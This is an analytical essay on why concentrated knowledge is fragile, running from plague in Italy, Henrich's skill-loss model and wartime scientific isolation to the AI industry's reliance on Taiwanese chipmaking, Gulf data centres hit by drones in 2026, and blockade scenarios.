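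These examples are a biased sample, because nobody can list the discoveries that people who died in 1630 would have made. They are also little guide to the ordinary improvements in dyeing, weaving or glassmaking that mattered more to the economy. But they make it hard to argue that plague ended Italian science. The Church was often the cause when Italian science did meet an obstacle. The Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his books, and he had to publish *Two New Sciences* in the Dutch city of Leiden. That fits Norberg's account of Italy's decline better than Alfani's.

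### Why the Black Death had a different effect

The Black Death killed at least as large a share of Italians as the later plagues did, yet Italian cities led Europe for another two centuries. One difference is that the Black Death also hit their competitors, so English clothmakers gained no advantage over Florentine ones. The plague of 1630 devastated northern Italy but spared most of the English and Dutch countryside.

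The sources of income had also changed. After 1348, survivors had gained mainly from having more land each, since a peasant who took over a dead neighbour's best field could grow more wheat with the same effort. Alfani accepts that the 1630 plague also eased the pressure of population on resources, but by then northern Italy's prosperity depended heavily on selling manufactured goods abroad. A weaver could not increase his output in the same way by taking over a second loom, because he could not work both.

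Alfani and Percoco use supply and demand to make the same point. When workers die, labour becomes scarce and wages should rise, as long as each survivor produces as much as before. If survivors produce less, because dyers have died and merchants have moved their money into land, employers have less reason to raise wages, which may rise only a little or even fall. Studies of some Italian cities found higher wages after the plague, but Alfani reports hardly any evidence that the 1630 epidemic brought lasting benefits, and he suspects that falling productivity cancelled out any gains.

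The Italian cities also had much less time to recover without competition. The cities that the Black Death hit hardest had needed about 150 years to catch up. In the 150 years after 1630, the Dutch built the largest merchant fleet in Europe and the British began to industrialize.

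## When concentration makes knowledge fragile

The Song court could no longer build Su Song's clock after the Jurchen took Kaifeng, but after the Mongols sacked Baghdad, astronomers elsewhere in the Islamic world did some of their best work. One obvious difference is that very few people had ever understood the clock, while several cities had capable astronomers. A field is concentrated if it depends on few centres, meaning places or organisations that hold a large share of its skilled people, records or equipment. Concentration makes knowledge easier to lose, but how much easier depends on the kind of shock and on whether the centres hold copies of the same knowledge or different parts of it.

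### Counting centres

Suppose a craft has n centres, each able to carry on without the others. Over a century, a local disaster such as a fire or a siege has a chance q of destroying any one centre, and these disasters strike independently. There is also a chance c of a common shock that destroys every centre at once. The craft disappears if the common shock comes, or if it does not come but every centre has its own disaster. So

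chance of losing every centre = c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

If q = 0.2 and c = 0.05, the chance of losing everything with one centre is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, or 24%. The values of q and c are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any historical craft.

| Number of centres | Chance of losing every centre | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 51.4% |
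| 5 | 5.0% | 68.9% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 89.8% |

Most of the benefit of adding centres comes from the second one. With five centres, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the common shock, and adding five more makes practically no difference. Making the common shock less likely, or putting one centre out of its reach, would help much more. If the common shock were half as likely, three centres would have a 3.3% chance of all being wiped out, which is lower than any number of centres could achieve at the original risk.

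Having more centres also makes it more likely that at least one will fall. Disasters destroy an average of 24% of the craft whether there is one centre or ten, because each centre faces the same risk. Several centres are still better because some usually survive and can train people to replace the dead. If nobody does the training, the craft will still disappear, but more slowly.

The formula also assumes that every centre can do the whole job. Suppose instead that five towns each make a different part of a clock, and none knows how to make another's part. Production then stops if any one town is lost, and the chance of losing at least one is 69%. A craft with five centres could therefore be very safe or very exposed, depending on whether each centre can do the whole job.

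Common shocks rarely destroy everything, and even the Black Death left survivors in nearly every city, so it is more realistic to treat such a shock as raising the risk everywhere. Suppose a master normally has a 30% chance of dying without a trained successor, and an epidemic raises this to 60%. For a craft with two masters, the chance that both die without successors rises from 9% to 36%. For a craft with ten masters, the chance that all ten do rises from almost nothing to 0.6%. The same epidemic is therefore much more likely to wipe out a rare craft than a common one. This fits the evidence that masons and other building workers came through the Black Death fairly well, and it gives some reason to suspect that rarer skills did not.

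### Henrich's model of skill loss

A group can also lose a skill without any disaster if it has too few learners. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) models how this could happen. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, wanted to explain the tools of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago.

When Europeans arrived, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. The archaeological record also suggests that Tasmanians stopped making some things their ancestors had made. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared.

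In the model, everyone in a generation of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse. The most common result falls short by α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn, and β measures how widely the results spread. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied, through luck or a successful experiment.

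Because of that long tail, the average learner does slightly better than the most common result, by 0.577β. The best of the N learners is, on average, a further β ln N above the average learner, and the next generation copies that person. Putting these together gives

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term lowers skill because copying is imperfect. The other term raises it and grows with N, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the teacher. A wider spread of results also helps, because if everyone made the same mistakes, there would be no lucky improvement for the next generation to copy.

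Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, so that β(0.577 + ln N) = α. Solving for N gives the critical population:

N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α/β is 8, this is e^7.423, or about 1,700 learners. With fewer than that, the group gets slightly worse at the skill in each generation. The number rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill, from about 620 learners at a ratio of 7 to about 4,550 at a ratio of 9.

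Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He excluded children and assumed that men and women did different work, which left about 1,000 possible learners for a particular skill. He then subtracted a fifth for older people, who were unlikely to take up new practices, leaving 800. In a group of that size, a skill with a ratio of 7 would keep improving, while one with a ratio of 8 would slowly decay. This fits his reading of the archaeology, in which stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared.

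It is not a strong test, because nobody had measured α or β for any of these tools. Henrich's comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, is more informative. The climate there was similar or harsher, so if cold seas and strong winds had made complicated tools useless in Tasmania, they should have done the same in Tierra del Fuego. But people there used bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they remained in contact with bigger groups to the north.

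N is the number of people who can learn from one another, wherever they live. At a ratio of 8, a field with 2,000 practitioners in regular contact would improve, but if they were split into five isolated groups of 400, every group would lose skill. Dispersing a field to protect it from invasion could therefore harm it if the new centres were small and had little contact with one another.

### Objections to the model

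Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They argue that the model's result depends on everyone copying the best performer. In their simulations, population size makes no difference when children copy only a parent or when people copy whatever is most common. When people copy at random, it matters only within a certain range. Several studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents.

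Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. If learners copy the best performer some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. This reply works only if people seek out the best performer fairly often. Vaesen and colleagues think the evidence suggests that people instead keep their parents' methods or choose other teachers more or less at random.

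They also point out that people can respond to a loss of skill. Learners who no longer have an excellent teacher can practise longer. A community whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 might accept the smaller catch, trade for food or hunt more, rather than switch from nets to something simpler.

Their most damaging evidence comes from Tasmania, where bone points are the only kind of artefact people are known to have stopped making. These were easy to produce by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to weave baskets, build seaworthy bark canoes and make necklaces from pierced shells, all of which Vaesen and colleagues consider harder. If the group had become too small to maintain difficult skills, it should have lost these harder ones first.

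Wider comparisons also give the model little support. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation for how complex a society's tools were. Two supported population size, one using 10 groups in Oceania and the other using 45 small food-producing societies. Neither accounted for specialization, which is usually greater in larger societies. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than a farmer who occasionally works iron, so a society with blacksmiths may have better tools even if few people learn the trade.

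The formula is therefore a poor way to calculate how many instrument makers a medieval city needed. But bad luck can eliminate a skill that only two or three people have, whether or not the formula is right. The objection about parents probably applies to many medieval crafts too, since an apprentice usually learned from one master, who was often his father. It applies less to mathematics and astronomy, where a student could learn from the best author available, even one who lived in another country or had died a century earlier. Books in effect add teachers to the group, as long as somebody can still understand them.

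### Why experts gather in one place

Experts have a reason to crowd into capitals despite the risk, because people who work near one another can learn things that nobody has written down. A dyer can watch a rival's assistant at work, or ask a neighbour why a batch went wrong. Working nearby matters most for tacit knowledge, which is hard to convey by letter.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) refers to several studies in which inventors cite patents from their own city, state or country more than expected. This suggests that knowledge crosses borders with some difficulty. Lower travel costs also lead scientists in different cities to collaborate more.

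Working close together may help scientists less than it appears to, however. Iaria and colleagues also cite research in which star scientists did not seem to make others in their department more productive, but did attract other good scientists to their universities. A famous centre may therefore owe some of its success to the people it attracts rather than to what they teach one another.

Some work also needs a lot of money in one place, as Guo Shoujing's calendar did. Five small courts would have been harder to destroy than one, but perhaps none would have produced the calendar.

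### Many competing states

Political power can be concentrated too. Cardwell's Law is the observation that societies rarely stay inventive for long. Mokyr argues that this did not end technical progress everywhere because Europe had many states. Opponents of innovation eventually gain the upper hand in each state, but they are unlikely to do so in all of them at once. An inventor who meets resistance in one country can leave for another, and a ruler who drives out skilled people risks strengthening a rival.

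The same reasoning applies to states as to centres. If a state has an 80% chance of being hostile to new ideas at any given time, a single empire would be hostile 80% of the time. Ten states that decided independently would all be hostile at once only about 11% of the time. Galileo benefited from this kind of division when he published his last great book in Leiden, beyond the reach of the Inquisition.

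Division also affects how well a region withstands invasion. In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that geography made China more likely to unite because its most serious threat came from the steppe to the north, and a single large state could best organize the defence. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions and remained divided. They argue that unity allowed China to tax its people less, so its population grew faster in peacetime, but also left it more vulnerable to occasional disasters. Their theory concerns population and government and does not measure invention, but it fits the registers from the Mongol wars, from which most northern households disappeared.

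Relying on political division for safety has two problems. Competing states fight wars, which can cause the shocks that division is supposed to limit, as when troops brought plague into Italy in 1629. States may also close themselves to new ideas for the same reason, in which case their decisions are not independent. If Chaney is right about the growing power of religious leaders, a scholar who moved between the rival states that replaced the Abbasid empire might have found the same kind of college in each.

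Mokyr also stresses that Europe's scholars corresponded across borders and read one another's books, so they formed, to a large extent, a single community despite living under many governments. An idea that a ruler suppressed in one state could survive in another, and scholars elsewhere would still hear about it. If borders had stopped letters and books, each country's scholars would have had far fewer people to learn from.

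### People and buildings

Medieval records are rarely good enough to show which losses mattered most. Economists have better evidence from the twentieth century, when scientists published regularly and some shocks hit certain groups much harder than others.

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities in 1933. Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these shocks to compare the effects of losing scientists with the effects of losing facilities. Some departments lost many scientists while others lost none, and bomb damage also varied. Neither loss depended on the quality of a department's research, so departments that lost little are a reasonable guide to how the others would have done without those losses.

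A 10% loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), while a 10% loss of facilities reduced it by 0.05. The dismissals reduced output in the long run, but the bombing did not. Losing star scientists was especially harmful because they attracted other successful scientists.

The result helps explain why Baghdad's libraries could reopen so soon after the sack, since there were still teachers and money to run them. But it comes from a time when most laboratories were fairly cheap, and buildings are easier to replace when the suppliers of equipment are still in business. It also measures the loss to German universities, which was larger than the loss to science as a whole because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad.

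### Cutting scientists off from one another

The First World War separated scientists from their colleagues abroad without destroying most of their universities. Iaria and colleagues studied what happened when Allied scientists and those of the Central Powers, mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary, lost access to each other's work. German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, so this was a serious loss for the Allies. The separation continued after the fighting because Allied scientists organized a boycott that lasted until 1926.

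The arrival dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on journal issues show how badly scientific contact suffered. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. International meetings also largely stopped. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918, and most congresses in the first years of peace excluded Germans.

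Iaria and colleagues examined the citations in papers from 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to domestic research. It seems that scientists mostly did not know about the newer work, because their citations of enemy papers from before the war did not fall disproportionately. If they had been refusing to cite their enemies for patriotic reasons, they should have stopped citing those papers too.

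To test whether this made scientists less productive, the study compared fields that had depended on the best foreign research with those that had depended on the best research at home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on work from the other camp, while American biologists had relied more on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign work also produced less research that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

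The many other ways war disrupts science do not seem to explain the result. It holds when the study compares scientists in the same camp or field, and when it leaves out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. Scientists who depended on foreign research were also no more likely to die than others.

Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of papers as for those who had depended on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost far more output than the rest. These results give some support to one idea in Henrich's model, since the scientists benefited from access to the best work even though they could still read plenty of good work from their own countries.

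Science continued despite the boycott. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, and German scientists were attending conferences again. The new quantum mechanics appeared in 1925 and 1926, near the end of the boycott, with important work done in Germany and in neutral Denmark and Switzerland. Neutral countries could stay in touch with both sides, and a few such links may be enough to keep a divided field from splitting completely.

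### When a star scientist dies

Waldinger's result suggests that losing an outstanding person does lasting damage to a department. Collaborators are affected too. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found that after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

In the working-paper version of the study, the stars died at an average age of 57, while still active in research. To estimate the loss to their collaborators, the study matched each collaborator with a similar scientist whose star was still alive, and compared the output of the two before and after the death. The average star had 47 collaborators in the data. If each lost 5 to 8% of their output, together they lost about as much as two to four scientists produce, in addition to the loss of the star.

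The loss was larger for collaborators who worked on topics similar to the star's, which suggests that they missed having the star's ideas. Working nearby made less difference, so some of the benefits of a great scientist can reach people in other cities. Collaborators who had worked with the star recently or often did not lose significantly more than the others, so the main problem was not the loss of a teammate. Collaborators of stars with good connections to funding bodies did not do noticeably worse either.

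*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at whole fields rather than just the star's collaborators and reached a more encouraging conclusion. It examined the deaths of 452 stars, some after long illnesses. It used keywords and the words in titles and abstracts to identify 3,076 small research areas in which these stars had worked, and matched them with areas where a comparable star had survived.

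Collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's area after the death, but everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase from everyone else offset their decline. Total output rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the area before. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were more likely than usual to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such an eminent person. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the main grant panels and only three had edited journals.

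The two studies are compatible, since after a star dies the star's circle can suffer for years while the field finds other people and sometimes improves. But American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members by 2015, many of whom had the training to move into a neighbouring area, whereas a thirteenth-century algebraist had very few potential successors. The deaths in the study also happened one at a time, while an epidemic that killed a master might also kill the people who would have taken his place. The later study includes a caution against applying its results to fields such as particle physics, where expensive equipment means that a few large teams do most of the work.

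### How well the historical cases fit

Song China has the clearest examples of knowledge that was fragile because few people had it. So few people could build Su Song's clock that the design could be lost when one city was captured. The later loss of the celestial element method is another example, although it is unclear whether the conquest caused it. The survival of Zhu Shijie's textbook in Korea is good evidence for Mokyr's argument about many states, even though the method took centuries to return to China.

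The sack of Baghdad did little lasting harm to science because knowledge was no longer concentrated there. Funding was much more concentrated, first in the caliph's court and then in Hulegu's family, so losing a single patron could do more damage than losing a library.

The Black Death is mostly a counterexample. It was the most widespread common shock of the four cases, yet Europe kept most of its crafts because survivors in each region could train new workers. Even Oxford's study of motion, which was concentrated in a small group, continued elsewhere. Egypt suffered more lasting damage because each village's irrigation depended on other villages' dykes, not because too few people knew how to repair a canal.

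Northern Italy shows that having several centres may not protect knowledge when one shock hits them all. Venice could hire skilled workers from other cities after the plague of 1575–77, but not after the plague of 1630, which struck many of those cities too. Yet Italy's decline was mainly a loss of people and customers, and most of the techniques survived. Violin making is closer to the simple model, because each town depended on so few makers that one man's survival may explain why Cremona kept the trade and Brescia did not.

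## War and the places on which AI research depends

Anyone can read about most of the basic methods of AI research, as an astronomer in thirteenth-century Damascus could read Ptolemy. But TSMC makes nearly all of the best AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. A war could therefore deprive researchers of the chips they need while leaving their knowledge almost intact.

| What AI research needs | Main suppliers or sites | Can others copy it? | Rough time to rebuild |
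|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips | TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, mostly in Taiwan; Samsung and Intel are the nearest rivals | Designs, yes; production skill, only slowly | 3–5 years for a factory, longer to match TSMC |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns | Only with great difficulty | Perhaps 10 years or more |
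| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | With difficulty | 2–4 years |
| Data centres | Hundreds of large sites, many run by a few companies | Yes | 1–3 years |
| Expert staff | Several thousand people at perhaps a dozen leading laboratories | Only by training | Months to hire, 5–10 years to train |
| Published methods | Countless copies worldwide | Yes | None |
| Model weights | A few secured sites for each closed model; very many copies of open ones | Yes, like any file | Hours from a copy, months to retrain |

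The rebuilding times are rough estimates, and each assumes that everything else in the table is still available, which might not be true in a war. AI hardware depends on parts from many suppliers. Sherry Hsiao reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Vera Rubin, the newest computing platform from the chip designer Nvidia, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan alone. Nvidia's rival AMD depends on a similar group of Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI went to TSMC to make its first chip.

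TSMC's hardest asset to replace is probably its engineers' skill at getting a high yield, which is the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and a small fault in any of them can ruin the chip. Two companies with the same machines can get very different yields, because engineers learn to find and correct the faulty step through long practice. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, like the knowledge needed to tend Su Song's clock.

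Model weights, by contrast, are easy to copy, and anyone can download those of open models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months. So if a war destroyed every leading laboratory and all its files, computers around the world would still hold models about as good as the best of four months earlier.

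The ability to make better models would survive less completely than the models themselves. Companies that release weights usually withhold their training data and much of their code. Some makers of open models have also been accused of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If they rely on distillation to keep up, their progress would slow once there was no better model to learn from.

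### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on a public cloud, a set of computers that many customers share and rent. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, points out that Russia and Ukraine had already treated data centres as targets. In his account, the Iranian strikes were the first military action to disrupt the services of a major American technology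 company.

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and AWS told customers that fighting the fires had also caused water damage (Fortune, 2026). Systems at banks, payment services and delivery companies across the region went down. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported soon afterwards that the ride-hailing company Careem and the food-delivery company Talabat were running again, but the bank ADCB's app was still down. Companies were recovering by moving to AWS sites in Europe, Asia and the United States. The newsletter's own website had also gone down, and its staff moved it abroad and restored the missing data by hand from their local systems.

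AWS had designed its service to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. But drones can hit several zones at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, and customers' standard recovery plans failed as a result.

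Repairs took far longer than AWS first indicated. In early March it warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026), and at the end of April it expected several more months of disruption (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). By then AWS had lost a second zone in Bahrain, and its entire Bahrain region was offline. In September it told customers that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to data held only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss as permanent.

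Most of the Bahrain customers avoided permanent data loss. According to the Reuters account in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), AWS began advising customers to leave after the first zone failed in March, and most moved before the second failed in April. For them the attack caused a relocation, often a short one. Customers who had neither moved nor kept a copy elsewhere lost their data permanently, just as books that existed only in Baghdad were lost.

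### The disagreement over Gulf AI

Before the war, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were planning 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing between them. The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi led by G42, an Emirati AI company. G42 is building the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others at a cost of about $30 billion.

Soliman argues that Iran meant to frighten investors away and failed. The Gulf still has cheap energy, government funds that can wait decades for a return, and a good position for serving users in South Asia and East Africa. He also thinks the Gulf's air defences did well enough to make protecting data centres feasible. Through 6 May, 253 of the 5,208 drones and 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles that Iran launched hit something.

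Those interception rates, of about 95% and 93%, are less reassuring for a single large site. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through and Iran sends 20 at one campus, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A drone could stop the computers by hitting the cooling equipment, which usually stands outside. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who said that destroying some of the chillers could take a data centre fully offline. He expects such attacks to become more common, and not only in the Middle East.

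By late October 2026, construction had mostly continued. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found no broad work stoppages on more than $100 billion of major projects, and G42's data-centre division still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE by the end of the year. But insurance costs had risen sharply, and a consultant who works with developers said their boards had become more cautious about new commitments. Iranian officials were also renewing threats against companies that work with American AI firms.

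Six people familiar with the Abu Dhabi campus told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans for the site, in a story The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The later phases will probably be a network of sites across the country, some of them underground, with air defences and backup power and cooling. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. OpenAI spoke of "good progress", though the Wall Street Journal found that it had still not signed a lease for the fifth of the campus it is expected to take, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

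Spreading chips across several sites is a sensible defence against drones, but it makes training large models harder. During training, thousands of chips each work on part of the problem and constantly exchange results. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that greater distance slows these exchanges, so training takes longer and the same money buys a smaller amount of useful computing. Dividing a site that answers users' questions does much less harm, because each question needs only a small group of chips.

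So far, Soliman has been right that the Gulf would keep building, and Winter-Levy that safety would cost a lot. Neither point shows how a direct hit would affect AI research. The damaged buildings mainly served ordinary cloud customers, who could rent computers elsewhere. A laboratory that lost one of the world's largest training clusters could copy its model weights to another country within hours, but might wait a year or more for enough available chips to continue at the same scale.

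The Gulf also depends on the United States for chips. A US rule of July 2026 lets G42 and its cloud company, Core42, buy advanced chips without an export licence only until 6 April 2027, unless they become American companies or obtain a new ruling. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain what becoming an American company would involve. The US government could therefore halt the Gulf's growth even if there were no drone attacks.

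### Helium, gas and the Strait of Hormuz

The war also threatened the helium supply of chip factories thousands of miles from the fighting. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers, and they account for a fifth of world consumption, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, trapped about a third of the world's supply. In March Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas plant that produces this helium, and Qatar said full repairs would take at least three years.

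Taiwan depended heavily on Qatar, which supplied nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Its factories apparently kept running despite this dependence, as buyers turned to other suppliers. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reported that the United States had become the leading source for all three by July. In November a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no chip plant closing. SK Hynix had told Reuters that its stocks and varied suppliers left "almost no chance" of harm.

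Smaller buyers had a harder time. One University of Chicago laboratory uses helium-cooled magnets for cancer and Alzheimer's research, and its supplier offered it half of the previous year's amount. Chipmakers can outbid a university because helium is a small enough part of an expensive chip's cost that they can bear a tripling of the helium price. The new arrangement is also fragile. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, and that suppliers have been drawing on underground reserves.

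Natural gas is a more serious weakness, because Taiwan needs far more of it and cannot store it for long. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and gas generates almost half of its electricity. Before the war, about a third of that gas came from Qatar, and the island's tanks held roughly 11 days' supply. With the strait closed, Taiwan had to compete with Japan, South Korea and Europe for replacement cargoes. It could buy them only because ships could still reach its ports.

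### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Discussions of a "Taiwan war" often do not distinguish between three kinds of action that would affect chip production very differently.

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships heading for Taiwan and describe this as law enforcement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set out how this might work in *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* (2024). China could turn back a few ships, or only those that refused to file customs papers with Beijing, without firing a shot. Finished chips are light and usually travel by air, so exports might continue for a while. Fuel and bulk chemicals come by sea, and even a quarantine that let most ships through could disrupt these supplies if insurers and shipowners became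 nervous. Chip production would probably slow or stop for short periods rather than end.

A military blockade of Taiwan would close the island's ports, and perhaps its airspace. CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade for *Lights Out?* (2025) and found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point. If no ships got through, natural gas ran out after about 10 days and coal after about seven weeks. The government could ration electricity to keep hospitals and water pumps running, but chip factories use a great deal of it and would be obvious candidates for cuts.

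A chip factory cannot restart quickly after an unplanned power cut. An advanced wafer takes about three months to process, so a power cut can ruin wafers at every stage of production, and engineers must then clean and recalibrate the machines. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, for a few days, and normal production took more than a month to return. Taiwan's factories would take longer to recover from a blockade lasting several months, but they and most of their staff would still be there.

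An invasion could destroy both. Even if the buildings survived, foreign suppliers would withdraw the engineers who maintain the machines, and the United States and its allies would probably stop selling parts and materials. Many of TSMC's staff might flee or refuse to work. China is therefore unlikely to gain a working TSMC by conquest. The Jurchen, similarly, carried off the parts of Su Song's clock but may never have got it running again. Hsiao, the Council on Foreign Relations writer, doubts in any case that chips are the motive, since Chinese regulators are considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign factories, including TSMC's.

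Bloomberg Economics calculated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output, and a blockade about 5%. The Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank, had earlier estimated the first-year cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output. Both estimates depend on guesses about sanctions and how quickly other factories could replace Taiwanese chips, and both predate much of the growth in AI spending. Share prices would probably collapse too, which could cut off research money even for laboratories with enough chips.

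US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, that China's leaders did not then plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. That judgement does not rule out a quarantine, which would need much less preparation than an invasion and could begin with less warning.

### What Arizona could cover

TSMC is spreading out its production, as the UAE is with its data centres. Its factories near Phoenix, Arizona, began making advanced chips in late 2024, and *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a plan to spend $250 billion on 10 plants in the United States. President Trump expects the country to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the new factories will make a meaningful difference in time, partly because of shortages of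 labour and water.

Arizona's output of silicon could still go a long way if AI had first call on it. In 2020, TSMC announced a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month for its first factory there. A wafer has room for about 60 dies (the individual pieces of silicon) of the size in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Suppose 40 of them work, and each finished chip needs two. The factory could then supply

20,000 × 12 × 40 ÷ 2 = 4.8 million chips a year.

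At roughly a kilowatt each, those chips would use almost as much power as the entire campus planned in Abu Dhabi. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that no phone or computer chips are made. The chips would also be a generation behind, since TSMC did not expect to make the finer silicon that Nvidia's newest designs need in Arizona until its second factory opened there in about 2027.

Taiwan also has most of the world's advanced packaging capacity for AI chips. Advanced packaging mounts a die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, with thousands of tiny connections between them, and the die is useless for AI without it. This step has often been a tighter bottleneck than making the dies. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but its dies still had to cross the Pacific for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a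 plant near Phoenix but did not plan to start production there until 2028.

Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, and Amkor and Samsung do so in South Korea, so a war over Taiwan would not eliminate packaging capacity. But Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to other companies' methods and test them again, which could take many months. Memory would also run short, because SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs mainly in South Korea, where a regional war could easily disrupt production, and Micron makes much of its own in Taiwan.

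TSMC's Arizona factories also depend on Taiwan for expertise. The company has relied on experienced Taiwanese staff to get the plants working, and it can send engineers from headquarters when yields fall. A war could cut off that help just as the plants became indispensable. Some engineers would probably escape and find work in Arizona, Japan or South Korea, as artisans who left the ruined southern Netherlands found work further north, but they would need time to rebuild what they had left behind.

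### What would happen if new chips stopped

The loss of new chips would not switch off existing ones. To see how much progress might continue, suppose that the world's stock of AI chips, measured by processing capacity, triples every year. Suppose also that algorithmic progress triples the results researchers get from the same chips. Both rates are close to estimates by Epoch AI. "Effective compute", the capacity of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Its doubling time is

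12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 9 = 3.8 months.

If new chips stop and methods continue to improve at the same rate, effective compute grows three times a year and doubles every

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 7.6 months.

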